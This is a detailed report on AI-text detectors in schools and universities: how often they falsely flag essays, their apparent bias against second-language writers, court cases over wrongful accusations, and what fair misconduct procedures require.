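Each applicant in the admissions study wrote five essays, so the data can be used to check how far this happens. The table compares the share of applicants with at least one false flag with the share expected if errors were independent. It counts "mixed" verdicts and verdicts of any confidence as flags, which gives more errors to compare.

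| Detector and year | Essays wrongly flagged | Applicants expected, if errors are independent | Applicants actually flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero, 2020 | 1.4% | 6.8% | 6.4% |
| GPTZero, 2021 | 1.0% | 4.9% | 4.7% |
| GPTZero, 2022 | 1.6% | 7.7% | 6.8% |
| Pangram, 2020 | 1.4% | 6.8% | 6.3% |
| Pangram, 2021 | 1.6% | 7.7% | 7.2% |
| Pangram, 2022 | 2.8% | 13.2% | 11.9% |

All six actual figures are slightly lower than they would be if the errors were independent, which suggests that false flags may have tended to fall on the same applicants. The differences are small, so the errors were close to independent in this group. A slight tendency for the same person to be falsely flagged again would matter more over 40 essays than over five, so the true figure for the student above could be somewhat less than a third.

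Recurring errors also weaken the argument that two flags on the same student can't be a coincidence. If errors are independent and the false positive rate is 1%, two honest essays by the same student have a 1 in 10,000 chance of both being flagged. But suppose all the errors fall on a tenth of the students, whose essays each have a 10% chance of a false flag. The overall rate is still 1%, but the chance that a randomly chosen honest student gets false flags on both essays is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. The second flag is still evidence, but it adds much less than it would if errors were independent.

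### Running a second detector

A teacher might check a flagged essay with another company's detector, but the second detector may well make the same mistake, because developers train both for the same task, often on similar kinds of text. If each had a 1% false positive rate, both would flag only one in 10,000 honest essays if their mistakes were independent, and more if their mistakes overlapped.

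In the earlier example, 90 of the 99 flags were correct and nine were false. If the second detector also catches 90% of AI essays, it would confirm 81 of the correct flags and miss the other nine AI essays. If its errors were independent of the first detector's, it would confirm about 0.1 of the nine false flags on average, and 99.9% of the confirmed flags would be correct. If it instead repeated half of the first detector's false flags, it would confirm 4.5 of them, and 95% of the confirmed flags would be correct, only a little better than the 91% from one detector.

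Nobody seems to have measured how often the leading detectors wrongly flag the same student essays. They do agree a good deal in general. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), researchers took 500 articles that Pangram had labelled human and 500 that it had labelled AI, and ran GPTZero on all of them:

| | GPTZero: human | GPTZero: AI or mixed |
|---|---|---|
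| Pangram: human | 490 | 10 |
| Pangram: AI | 108 | 392 |

The two agreed on 88% of the articles. Chance alone would produce agreement on half of them, so the researchers also give Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for this:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.882 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.764

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Karr and colleagues found less agreement on academic abstracts and AI rewrites of them, with a kappa of 0.50 to 0.54. These figures don't show that both detectors are right when they agree. Most of the agreement could come from easy texts that any good detector would classify correctly, while the honest essays that schools worry about are hard to classify.

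Karr and colleagues found a possible reason for shared mistakes. Both detectors tended to give higher scores to texts with more long words and academic vocabulary. The researchers pooled original abstracts with AI rewrites, so this pattern may only reflect how AI writes. But if the detectors do respond to the vocabulary itself, a student with a formal style would risk a false flag from both.

Using several detectors does more harm than good if a teacher acts on a flag from any one of them. If five independent detectors each wrongly flag 1% of essays written without AI, such an essay has a 4.9% chance of getting at least one flag. A teacher who keeps trying free detectors until one confirms a suspicion unintentionally creates this risk.

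A student can make the same mistake in reverse by looking for a detector that clears her essay. Of the 500 articles that Pangram had flagged as AI, GPTZero labelled 108 as human. Karr and colleagues found that agreement between detectors fell much further, to a kappa of about 0.2, after a humanizer had reworded the texts. A clean result from a second detector gives a teacher some reason to doubt the first, but the second detector may have missed an AI essay.

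## Are detectors unfair to students who write in a second language?

A detector can have a low overall false positive rate but a much higher one for a particular group of students. Suppose second-language writers hand in a fifth of a school's essays, and a detector wrongly flags 5% of theirs and none of anyone else's. Its overall rate is only 1%. The best-known evidence of this bias comes from an experiment that Stanford University researchers ran in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release.

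### The Stanford experiment

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors: OriginalityAI, GPTZero, ZeroGPT, Sapling, Crossplag, Quill.org's AI Writing Check and OpenAI's old GPT-2 detector. The test used 91 essays for the TOEFL English exam, taken from a Chinese education forum, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders from the ASAP collection. All the essays were written before ChatGPT was released, so any that a detector flagged as AI-generated were flagged by mistake.

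They then had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays to sound more like a native speaker's and simplify the vocabulary of the American essays to sound less like a native speaker's. The table shows the average false positive rate of the seven detectors.

| Essays | Original | After ChatGPT changed the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| TOEFL | 61.2% | 11.8% (enriched) |
| US eighth grade | 5.2% | 56.7% (simplified) |

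Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 (98%) were flagged by at least one detector. Later papers sometimes misreport this figure. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), for example, attributes it to a single detector.

All seven detectors flagged the same 18 essays. If their errors had been independent, all seven would have flagged about three of the same essays at most (0.612⁷ × 91). The detectors therefore shared many of their mistakes, so a student wrongly flagged by one could not rely on a second detector to correct the error.

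Rewriting by ChatGPT made these detectors less likely to flag the TOEFL essays as AI-generated, and it did the same for ChatGPT's own essays. Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT write 31 college application essays, then told it to make them more literary. The detectors caught up to 100% of the first versions but at most 13% of the rewritten ones.

Second-language students now take a risk if they have a chatbot enrich their vocabulary. Pangram and GPTZero often flag text that a chatbot has polished, so doing this may make a flag more likely.

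### Why plain wording can look machine-made

Liang and colleagues' explanation is based on perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. People writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences. Common words are easier to predict, so these writers' essays have lower perplexity, and a detector that treats low perplexity as a sign of AI will flag more of them. James Zou, one of the researchers, told Optics & Photonics News that "complex and fancier words" make a text more likely to pass as human.

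Suppose a language model gives nine words in a ten-word sentence a probability of 0.1 each. The sentence has a perplexity of 9.3 if the tenth word is "hard", with a probability of 0.2, and 14.8 if it is "onerous", with a probability of 0.002. A student who doesn't know the word "onerous" has to write the more predictable sentence.

The Stanford essays fit this explanation. The 18 that every detector flagged had lower perplexity than the rest. Perplexity rose when the vocabulary was enriched and fell when it was simplified. Liang and colleagues also examined 1,574 papers accepted by a machine-learning conference with a submission deadline two months before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors in countries where English is not the native language had lower perplexity, even among papers with similar reviewer ratings. That difference was barely statistically significant.

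Mistakes and odd phrases are harder to predict, so they raise perplexity and should make an essay look more human to a perplexity-based detector. Some later papers get this backwards. Li and Wan (2025), in *Who Writes What*, suggest that detectors may flag weaker writers because of "errors or unidiomatic expressions". A trained classifier could treat mistakes as a sign of either human or AI writing, depending on its training essays.

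Learners' essays often have plain vocabulary, which lowers perplexity, and mistakes, which raise it. This may explain why Park and colleagues found that simple predictability measures gave manuscripts by non-native writers higher AI scores after professional editing. The scores rose most for the manuscripts that editors had changed most. The editors corrected grammar and awkward phrasing, which probably made the text easier to predict, whereas ChatGPT had replaced plain words with rarer ones in the Stanford test.

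### What the experiment left open

Critics, including the ETS researcher Hao, often point to the small sample, which Liang and colleagues also acknowledge. Chance alone can't explain a gap between 61% and 5%, even with only about 90 essays in each group. The greater problem is that 91 essays from one exam and one website may not be typical of second-language writing.

The two groups also differed in more than first language. The American writers were about 13 or 14 years old and answered different questions. Their spelling mistakes may have raised the perplexity of their essays. Turnitin adds that the TOEFL essays were all under 150 words, a length at which detectors make more mistakes. A fairer comparison would use essays of similar length, written on the same question by native and second-language writers of the same age.

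The vocabulary test partly answers this objection, because the two groups' false positive rates nearly swapped when ChatGPT reworded the same essays. This is good evidence that word choice strongly affected those detectors, though ChatGPT may have changed more than the wording. It is weaker evidence of how often the detectors would flag second-language students in an ordinary class.

The detectors have also changed. Most of the seven relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Quill.org and its partner CommonLit had withdrawn AI Writing Check by August 2023, according to The Markup's *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (2023). GPTZero replaced its perplexity measure with a trained classifier that autumn. Liang and colleagues did not test Turnitin, the detector at issue in many university cases.

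Even so, articles from 2026 still use the 61% figure as evidence about current detectors:

- Aformeziem (2026), in *Catching the wrong students*, cites it in July in an argument about British universities and Turnitin.
- Do (2026), in *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, cites it in August without saying when the test took place. Do, who runs an education technology company, also mentions a study of 160 real student assignments with no false positives.
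- Goldbach (2026), in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, repeats the figure from Do's article in November but leaves out the study with no false positives. Goldbach's company sells software that documents how students write.

### Detectors trained on exam essays

In 2024, Yang Jiang, a research scientist at ETS, and colleagues including Hao built detectors for essays in the GRE, the American graduate school exam. They trained the detectors on essays by ChatGPT and by real candidates, then compared the results for native and non-native English speakers. Jiang reports that the detectors were close to 100% accurate. Hao reports that carefully developed detectors did not necessarily disadvantage non-native speakers.

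Emi (2025), in *How accurate is Pangram AI Detection on ESL?*, puts the number of non-native writing samples at around 2,000, more than 20 times as many as in the Stanford test. Emi, who works for Pangram, also notes that the ETS detectors used perplexity among other measurements. Using perplexity therefore doesn't by itself make a detector biased. If the training essays include many by second-language writers, a classifier can learn that people often use plain wording too, and give more weight to other clues.

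The ETS studies show that a detector can avoid this bias, but not that the detectors schools buy avoid it. Jiang and colleagues tested no commercial detectors, and their own had advantages that a homework detector lacks. ETS knows the essay prompts in advance, supervises the exam, sets a time limit and has thousands of genuine answers to train on. The candidates are also applying to graduate school, so their English is probably better than that of a 14-year-old who has just moved to an English-speaking country.

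Hao agrees that detection is easier under exam conditions, but warns that detectors may still make more mistakes with some groups, including second-language writers. A school can't assume that equal error rates on GRE essays will carry over to history coursework, because a new prompt or collection of essays can sharply raise a detector's false positive rate.

### The companies' tests on learners' essays

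Detector companies have run larger tests on homework-style writing. They mainly used three public collections: ELLIPSE, written by English learners in American schools; ICNALE, by university students in Asia; and PELIC, by English learners at the University of Pittsburgh.

| Detector and date of test | Learners' essays | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Turnitin, 2023 | Up to 2,000 of at least 300 words | 1.4% |
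| GPTZero, October 2023 | The 91 Stanford TOEFL essays | 1.1%, or 7.7% with "possible AI" verdicts |
| Pangram, 2024 | 3,907 from ELLIPSE | 0% |
| Pangram, 2024 | 5,600 from ICNALE | 0.09% |
| Pangram, 2025 | 25,021 from ELLIPSE, ICNALE, PELIC and the Stanford test | 0.03% |
| GPTZero 5.0 | The 91 Stanford TOEFL essays | 0% |

The 2023 GPTZero figures and the 2024 Pangram figures come from Emi and Spero, and Emi supplies the percentage for Turnitin.

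Turnitin's false positive rate for native speakers was 1.3%, and the company concluded that its detector showed no significant bias on texts of at least 300 words. But if each group had 2,000 essays, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.7 percentage points, so the test could have missed a gap of half a percentage point. On texts of 150 to 300 words, the gap was larger and the false positive rates were well above the company's 1% target. Turnitin had by then set a minimum length of 300 words.

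Pangram falsely flagged eight of 25,021 learners' essays, whereas its general rate of 0.01% would produce two or three false flags. Emi says that the rate for learners is not significantly higher than the general rate, but if the errors were independent, chance alone would produce at least eight false flags less than 1% of the time. Learners may therefore face a slightly higher risk, although Pangram falsely flagged only about one in 3,100 of their essays.

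GPTZero also reports no false flags on 10,402 PERSUADE essays, but these include native speakers' work as well as English learners'. There are so few Stanford essays that its result on them rules out only a false positive rate above about 3%. Those essays have also been public since 2023, and developers know that critics will test on them, so good results on them are weaker evidence than good results on new essays. Emi says Pangram kept all four collections out of its training data.

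Some independent evidence comes from *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, which found that GPTZero and Pangram very rarely gave firm "AI" verdicts to essays written before ChatGPT's release. Those false positive rates cover all applicants to a selective American master's programme, including native speakers, so they are weaker evidence about younger students or people who have only recently begun to write in English.

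### Autistic writers and other groups

Some autistic students say that detectors mistake their writing for AI. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, tested this by running OpenAI's GPT-2 detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts, some from forums for autistic people and the rest from general forums with similar personal stories. The detector flagged 1.9% of posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others.

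Posts from the autism forums tended to be shorter, so Chambers and Kelley repeated the test on the first 300 words of about 33,000 longer posts. The detector flagged 1.7% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.2% of the others. Perplexity doesn't explain the gap, since it was about the same in both groups, or slightly higher in the posts from the autism forums.

Chambers and Kelley could not confirm who was autistic, and they used an outdated detector on casual writing. Some of the posts were also recent enough for AI to have written them. Park and colleagues found that a version of the same detector flagged 93% of academic manuscripts, so its results can vary greatly with the material or the setup. The small gap in Chambers and Kelley's test is a good reason to test current detectors on essays by autistic students, but it doesn't show that those detectors are biased.

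Chambers and Kelley also cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment. Twice as many Black teenagers as white or Latino teenagers said so. Teachers can also suspect students without using a detector, so the survey can't show whether detectors caused the difference.

*BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) compared four open-source detectors across groups that differed in age, school grade, dialect and other characteristics. Each of its more than 200,000 samples has an AI-generated version that imitates the group's style. The main disparity was in the share of AI texts the detectors caught, which was especially low for texts imitating underrepresented groups. This doesn't mean the detectors wrongly flagged more writing by members of those groups.

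### Equal error rates but unequal numbers of flags

A detector with the same false positive rate for everyone can still flag second-language students more often than others if more of them use AI for translation or editing. Karr and colleagues warn of this risk. They found that Pangram flagged at least 64% of academic abstracts after light AI editing.

Suppose a school allows students to polish their essays with AI, and 100 of its 1,000 native speakers and 300 of its 1,000 second-language students do so. A detector that flags 64% of polished essays and 0.1% of the rest would flag about 65 native speakers and 193 second-language students, none of whom broke a rule. Retraining the detector on more essays by second-language students would not solve this problem, because the detector is correctly identifying AI editing that the school permits.

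Teachers can also create a disparity by choosing whose work to check. If a teacher runs every second-language student's essay through a detector but only one in five of the others, an honest second-language student is five times as likely to get a false flag, even if the detector is equally accurate for both groups. Emi also warns about selective checking.

### How the risk varies by detector

The case against detectors that rely only on predictability is strong. Park and colleagues ran 13 open detectors on manuscripts that non-native writers had submitted for editing between 2018 and 2022. The manuscripts included academic papers and many admissions essays.

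| Detectors | Human manuscripts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Four simple measures of predictability | 99.8% to 100% |
| Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+, which compare probabilities in more complex ways | 25% and 20% |
| Binoculars, BiScope, DiVeye and DetectLLM-LRR, also based on language-model probabilities | 0% to 0.6% |
| RoBERTa and RADAR, trained classifiers | 93% and 88% |
| A classifier trained on the MAGE collection | 17% |

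These figures show how often the detectors failed on second-language writing, but they don't measure bias, because the test had no native speakers for comparison. Park and colleagues also converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5, so some of the worst results might improve with a better threshold. With the same settings, a school would still have wrongly flagged most of these writers or almost none of them, depending on which detector it chose.

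Li and Wan's results are another reason not to treat all probability-based detectors alike. They tested ten detectors on ICNALE essays and AI imitations of them. English proficiency affected the accuracy of every detector, but not always to the learners' disadvantage. After they adjusted for other differences between the writers, Binoculars was about 95% accurate for learners in countries where English is a foreign language and 90% for native speakers, of whom there were only 73. However, AI had written over nine-tenths of the essays, so these figures mostly reflect how many AI essays the detector caught.

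The evidence supports judging each trained classifier separately. An exam board can make a classifier fair to its own candidates by training it on enough of their essays, as ETS did. An old or narrowly trained classifier may be unsafe to use on anyone's essays, including those of second-language writers.

Current versions of GPTZero and Pangram appear to lead to very few false accusations against second-language writers when schools act only on firm "AI" verdicts, though most of the evidence on these writers comes from the companies themselves. The Stanford figure of 61% should not be used as evidence against these versions. Turnitin's own 2023 test, the main evidence on its detector, supports a small or negligible gap in false flags between second-language and native writers on essays of at least 300 words, but not on shorter ones. A school with many new English learners could test its detector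 on essays they wrote under supervision. If it found no false flags in about 300 such essays, it could be reasonably confident that the false-flag rate for those students was below 1%.

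## What happens to students who are wrongly accused?

The consequences of a false flag depend mostly on how the school handles the accusation. A student may face none if her teacher talks to her and drops the matter, but she may also lose a grade or a job, or spend more than a year on appeals.

One of the first cases to make the news came in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release. An instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce pasted students' essays into ChatGPT, asked whether it had written them, and withheld grades from students when it answered yes. Some of these students were about to graduate. ChatGPT's answers to that question are worthless as evidence. The university said at the time that nobody had failed the class or missed graduation over the issue. It had cleared several students, and one had admitted using ChatGPT.

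More recent accusations usually start with a purpose-built detector, but some teachers still treat its output as proof. In September 2025, a teacher at a Maryland high school sent a student a screenshot showing a 30.76% probability that she had used AI to write about the music she listens to. According to Michigan Public (2025), the student asked the teacher to try another detector, got no reply and lost marks. If the figure was a probability, the detector had rated her work as more likely to be human-written than AI-generated.

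Some students get a bad grade reversed without going to court. Wallace (2026), in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments*, reports that a student at the University of Houston-Downtown received an F after being accused of submitting AI-generated work, and successfully appealed. In *TurnItOff*, a petition at the same university, a student describes getting a zero on a 400-word assignment after a detector flagged all of it. According to the petition, the professor said the only option was to report the student for academic dishonesty and let the student appeal.

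### A score of 100% at Adelphi University

Orion Newby's dispute with Adelphi University, a private university near New York City, is unusually well documented because it ended in a court judgment. Newby, who is autistic, was in his first semester when he wrote an essay on Christianity and Islam with help from a tutor in a university programme for students with disabilities. The judge, Marber (2026), in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, sets out what followed:

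| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 November 2024 | Newby hands in the essay |
| 17 November 2024 | His professor gives it a zero |
| 20 November 2024 | The professor meets Newby and reports him; Newby denies using AI |
| 3 December 2024 | The academic integrity officer sends Newby to a plagiarism workshop |
| 5 December 2024 | Newby appeals |
| 7 December 2024 | The same officer rejects the appeal |
| 18 July 2025 | Newby sues |
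| 28 January 2026 | Marber annuls the finding |

Turnitin had given the essay an AI score of 100%. Newsday reports that the professor also thought it didn't sound like Newby or any other college student and said Newby had admitted using Grammarly. Newby says he had mentioned getting help with his grammar from a tutor, not from Grammarly. His parents ran the essay through Grammarly's AI detector and ZeroGPT, and both rated it as human.

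Marber gave four main reasons for annulling the finding, and none of them was that Turnitin had got it wrong:

1. The day after the finding, the professor emailed Newby that he had expected the integrity office to reach its own decision. Instead, he wrote, its system apparently "defaults you as responsible unless you contest the claim again". Marber held that this email undermined the accusation.
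2. Newby had no chance to consult an adviser of his choice, a right that Adelphi's code of conduct gives to students.
3. The officer didn't consider the two detector results in Newby's favour.
4. The officer who issued the finding also decided the appeal.

The first reason is debatable, since the professor may only have been telling Newby how to get a proper review. The third doesn't depend on how good the parents' detectors were, because Adelphi's code required a decision based on the relevant information. A clean result from a free detector is weak evidence that a student wrote an essay, but the officer still had to weigh it.

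A New York court reviewing a private university's discipline considers only whether the university followed its own rules and had a rational basis for its decision. Adelphi had failed both tests, so Marber ruled for Newby without deciding who wrote the essay.

The workshop was a mild penalty, but a second finding could have led to suspension or expulsion. Newby's mother told Newsday that this risk left the family "no choice" but to sue, and that they had spent six figures on legal costs. Marber ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record but did not grant his request for repayment of tuition, fees and costs.

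### Thousands of referrals at Australian Catholic University

*University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) cites internal documents from Australian Catholic University that record nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university calls these figures "substantially overstated". One student can have several cases, so the 6,000 accused students reported in some accounts may include duplicates.

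A nursing student in her final year waited six months for the university to clear her. Her transcript showed "results withheld" during that time, which she believes is partly why she missed out on a graduate position. A Turnitin report marked 84% of a trainee paramedic's essay as AI-written. When he asked for further evidence, the university sent him the same essay without the highlighting. He handed over dozens of pages to show that he had done the work himself. Integrity officers also asked students for their notes and internet search histories, a practice the university says it has ended.

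The university says it dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, and immediately dismissed any in which Turnitin's AI score was the only evidence. Bergin found emails and documents indicating that staff regularly relied on the score alone. Both accounts could be partly true if some staff opened cases because of a score and others later dismissed them, though the students would still have faced an accusation in the meantime. The university stopped using the detector in March 2025 and has said it regrets the effect of slow investigations on some students.

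### Findings that survived in court

Some students who deny using AI lose their cases, and the universities and schools that have won in court had more evidence than a detector score. In August 2024, Haishan Yang, a doctoral student at the University of Minnesota, took an exam that allowed class materials but no AI. Brown (2026) reports in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* that a committee of four graders suspected him of using it. One of them put the exam questions to an AI program and found its answers comparable to Yang's. According to the law firm Steptoe, in *AI and plagiarism in higher education*, Yang's exam answers also differed from his earlier writing and contained ideas the class had not covered.

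Yang sent a 35-page denial and chose a formal hearing, where he had an advocate and could question witnesses. The panel unanimously found that he had probably used AI and ordered his expulsion. It cited the graders' judgement, irrelevant sources, missing citations and inconsistencies in his testimony. The panel had also seen an AI-probability score, over Yang's objection, but did not rely on it. A federal court dismissed one of Yang's lawsuits in October 2025, and the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the expulsion in February 2026, about 18 months after the exam.

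The graders' ability to recognise AI writing is the weakest part of this evidence, because the English teachers in the ArguGPT experiment were often wrong. Unlike those teachers, Yang's graders knew the course and could compare his answers with a chatbot's. A year earlier, Yang had also handed in homework containing the words "make it more casual, like a foreign student write but no ai", according to Gizmodo's *Minnesota grad student expelled for allegedly using AI is suing school*. He said he had used AI only to check his English, and he got a warning.

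The appeal court, like Marber, considered whether the university had followed its procedures and had substantial evidence, not whether it would have reached the same verdict. Yang complained that the university gave him a link to some of the AI-generated evidence only at the end of the hearing. The court replied that he had known about the AI evidence and the charges for months.

In December 2023, Hingham High School in Massachusetts found that two students had used AI to cheat on a history project. Turnitin had flagged their documentary script, and the teacher then checked its revision history, which provided the strongest evidence. One student had spent less than an hour on work that took others seven to nine hours, according to Fisher Phillips' *Court backs school in AI cheating case*. The project also cited books that don't exist, including one by "Jane Doe". Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's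 *Court upholds public school’s discipline for student’s AI use* adds that the students had copied large parts of the script from Grammarly's AI tool.

The student got failing grades for parts of the project, a Saturday detention and a temporary bar from the National Honor Society. His parents sued in September 2024. Two months later, Levenson (2024), a federal magistrate judge, declined in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* to order the school to undo the punishment while the lawsuit continued. The dispute was mainly about whether the school had made its rules clear, rather than who wrote the script. Levenson held that officials could reasonably treat the copying as ordinary academic dishonesty, according to Route Fifty's *Judge rebuffs family’s bid to change grade in AI cheating case* (2024). By the time of the ruling, the society had admitted the student.

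Invented references were also part of a case in Dubai, where a court upheld a university's decision to dismiss a master's student over an AI-written thesis, as Ali reports in *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master’s programme*. Invented references are better evidence than a detector score because anyone can check whether a book exists. But they aren't conclusive, since students also miscopy real references.

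### Why teachers pursue these cases

Teachers have good reasons to follow up their suspicions. A student who gets a high mark for a chatbot's essay devalues the marks of classmates who did their own work, and may take a place or a prize from one of them. Goldbach cites research that England's higher education regulator published in November 2026 with the charity Advance HE. The research drew on the views of 244 staff and 91 students, and concluded that students could frequently use AI in ways that nobody could reliably detect.

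Some teachers also feel that their institutions would rather not know about AI cheating. KPRC AM 950's *Ivy League Professor Slams University Over AI Cheating Scandal Response* (2026) reports that an Ivy League economics professor said his university would have done nothing about students who used AI to cheat on a midterm if he had not gone public. Jim Samuel, who researches AI at Rutgers University, told Newsday that it is usually hard to say with much certainty that a person used AI. He still thinks it would be "very counterproductive" to do nothing and let students believe they can get top grades by using it.

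The staff who investigate suspected cheating have little time or training for it. Leah Kaufmann, an academic and union official at Australian Catholic University, told Bergin that staff were "struggling to keep up" with rules that were missing or changed every semester. Newsday reports that many part-time lecturers in the United States earn about $2,000 per class. Investigating one essay carefully can take hours, so it is tempting to rely on a detector's percentage score instead.

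Academics also disagree about their own use of AI. Palmer (2026), in *What’s Really Fueling Higher Ed’s AI “Witch Hunt”?*, describes a mathematics professor at Berkeley who, after Pangram labelled an opinion article 33% AI-generated, insisted that AI had only helped edit it. Students accused of cheating often offer the same defence.

### What a fair procedure requires

The rules vary between countries and institutions. According to the *Casework note* from the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the ombudsman for university students in England and Wales, the university has to prove that the student broke a rule. Some hearings put the burden on the student instead. A student at the University of Melbourne told UMSU, the student union, that a panel had asked only whether there was any reason the writing might have come up as AI-generated. The university dropped the allegation a week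 later.

The university has to show that the student more likely than not broke the rules, a lower standard than a criminal court's proof beyond reasonable doubt. The OIA calls this the balance of probability, and Adelphi called it a "preponderance" of the relevant information.

In theory, a flag from a good detector could meet that standard by itself. In the earlier example of 1,000 essays, 90 of the detector's 99 flags were correct, which is well above 50%. A panel that relied only on the flags would find all 99 students guilty, including the nine honest ones. Only evidence about the individual student can separate those nine from the rest. Conestoga College in Canada, which also uses "more likely than not", tells its staff in *Evaluating Evidence* that Turnitin's AI score is a useful red flag but not enough to meet the standard. Steptoe similarly advises universities to treat a flag as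 a lead to follow up.

Students need to see the evidence to answer an accusation. The OIA expects universities to tell them in writing what they may have done wrong, give them enough notice of meetings, and share everything relevant, including the detector's report. A percentage alone gives students little to respond to, but if the report highlights passages, they can explain how they wrote them.

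The main kinds of evidence about authorship are:

- **Notes, plans and drafts.** The OIA suggests asking for these explicitly, since an accused student may not realise that they matter.
- **File history.** This can help either side, as the Hingham case shows. The OIA says the university should explain what it thinks the data mean and let the student respond.
- **An oral examination, or viva.** Examiners ask about the essay's content and how the student prepared it. They should allow for how long ago the student wrote it.
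- **Earlier work.** A sudden change of style may be suspicious, but the student should know which pieces the panel is using and have a chance to explain the differences.

The OIA also asks universities to consider whether a disability or a first language other than English could have made a student's writing look suspicious. A University of Michigan student argues in a lawsuit that her anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorders contribute to a writing style that looks like AI, according to Government Technology's *Student Sues University of Michigan Over AI Misconduct Accusation*. She also says the university denied her disability accommodations during her appeal.

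Five cases that the OIA has published, all under the title *AI and academic misconduct*, give an idea of how often universities fall short of this standard when students complain:

| Student | Evidence against the student | Student's answer | Result of the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic student | Detector report, comparison with earlier essays | Supplied notes and plans; the detector had flagged an earlier essay that the university accepted as the student's own | Upheld |
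| International student, coursework | Turnitin flag, poor answers in a viva | The viva came long after submission; believed Grammarly was allowed | Upheld |
| International student, module assignment | Turnitin flag, viva | Disputed the detector's reliability; said the university had misunderstood a tutor's role | Partly upheld |
| Postgraduate | Turnitin flag, false references | Supplied the real sources and earlier drafts | University agreed to reconsider |
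| Student with a dissertation | Said in a viva that AI had helped write it, but had not declared this | Alleged a fault in the procedure | Rejected |

These cases are not a random sample, so the high share of successful complaints is weak evidence about misconduct cases in general. They do show that a university can make mistakes even when it considers more than the detector's result. The autistic student's panel examined the essay itself, but compared it with earlier work it had not shown the student and did not properly consider the notes and plans. The student got a zero and lost the first appeal. After the OIA stepped in, the university reconsidered the case and found no misconduct.

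In the partly upheld case, the OIA found that the panel had misreported the viva. The student had said they used Google to find synonyms because English was not their first language, and the university treated this as an admission of using AI to translate and paraphrase. The university had also not asked for drafts, although its own procedures said it would. But the OIA accepted a separate finding that someone else had given the student too much help, so the student was not fully cleared.

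In the postgraduate's case, the OIA was concerned that the university had not explained why it rejected the student's account of how the false references happened, although such references are often a sign of AI. In the coursework case, the OIA upheld the complaint of a student who said that the long wait for a viva had affected their memory of the work. The OIA saw no reason to overturn the finding on the dissertation, where the student's own statement made a detector unnecessary.

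School pupils often have fewer formal protections. In Palo Alto, California, a teacher had a student rewrite an essay on *The Crucible* in person after Turnitin flagged 76% of it. The family sued, alleging that staff had wrongly penalised the student and not followed a formal grading procedure. The district had no overall policy on AI, according to The Almanac, so teachers dealt with suspected use on their own. The family dropped the lawsuit in September 2026, according to the Palo Alto Daily Post article *Family drops lawsuit that disputed PAUSD’s claims their son cheated*, leaving it unresolved who wrote the essay.

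### How many accusations are false?

Nobody knows how many students are falsely accused, because universities rarely establish that a student is innocent. A panel may drop a case because the student proved authorship, the evidence was thin or the panel ran out of time, so some students whose cases are dropped did use AI. Some honest students accept a small penalty to avoid months of argument, and the university counts them as confirmed cases. The share of cases dismissed could therefore be higher or lower than the share of false accusations.

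The figures from Australian Catholic University show how hard these counts are to interpret. If the university did have 6,000 referrals and dismissed a quarter, it dismissed about 1,500. But it also says that only about half of its confirmed breaches involved AI. If 90% of referrals were about AI, only 600 were about anything else. That would allow at most about 600 confirmed breaches without AI and, since the two groups are about equal, about 600 with it. The university would then have confirmed AI use in no more than 11% of its 5,400 AI referrals. Alternatively, the 90% figure may be too high, as the university suggests, or many cases that began as AI referrals may have ended as findings of some other offence. Without a breakdown by type of offence, it's impossible to tell which explanation is right.

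Surveys can't establish how many students are wrongly accused. In a survey reported by Newsday, 73% of American college professors said they had dealt with academic integrity issues involving students' use of AI, but this figure includes justified accusations. The American teenagers who reported false accusations in the 2023 survey were judging their own cases, and the researchers could not check their accounts.

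Formal complaints give only a minimum count of cases. The OIA says it still receives few complaints about AI, although it understands that cases within universities are rising. It suggests that students may not complain when the penalty is light. Complaining also takes time and sometimes money, and a student who has already graduated or changed course may see little point.

### What an accusation does to students

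The best measurements of distress come from Australia. Curtis and White (2026), in *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct*, asked 771 university students whether they had ever been investigated for misconduct, and 22 (about 3%) said they had. Those 22 then filled in a standard type of questionnaire about their depression, anxiety and stress during the investigation. More than half scored in the extremely severe range for anxiety, the top 2% for the general population, and half reported severe symptoms of depression. Only three were in the normal range on all the measures.

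Curtis and White compared these scores with those of more than 1,000 students who had not faced an investigation and more than 2,000 Australian adults. They are confident that the allegations were the most likely cause. But the students were recalling how they had felt, and nobody had measured their anxiety before the allegations. Students who were already struggling may have been more likely to break the rules or attract suspicion. The sample had only 22 students, so the true share with extremely severe anxiety could be from about a third to three-quarters.

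The study also covered every kind of misconduct, and some of the students may have been guilty. It therefore measures the distress of being investigated, not the additional effect of a false accusation. Distress was greater when the process took longer. One student, whose case took about six weeks, moved back home because of anxiety. Several of the AI cases described here lasted much longer.

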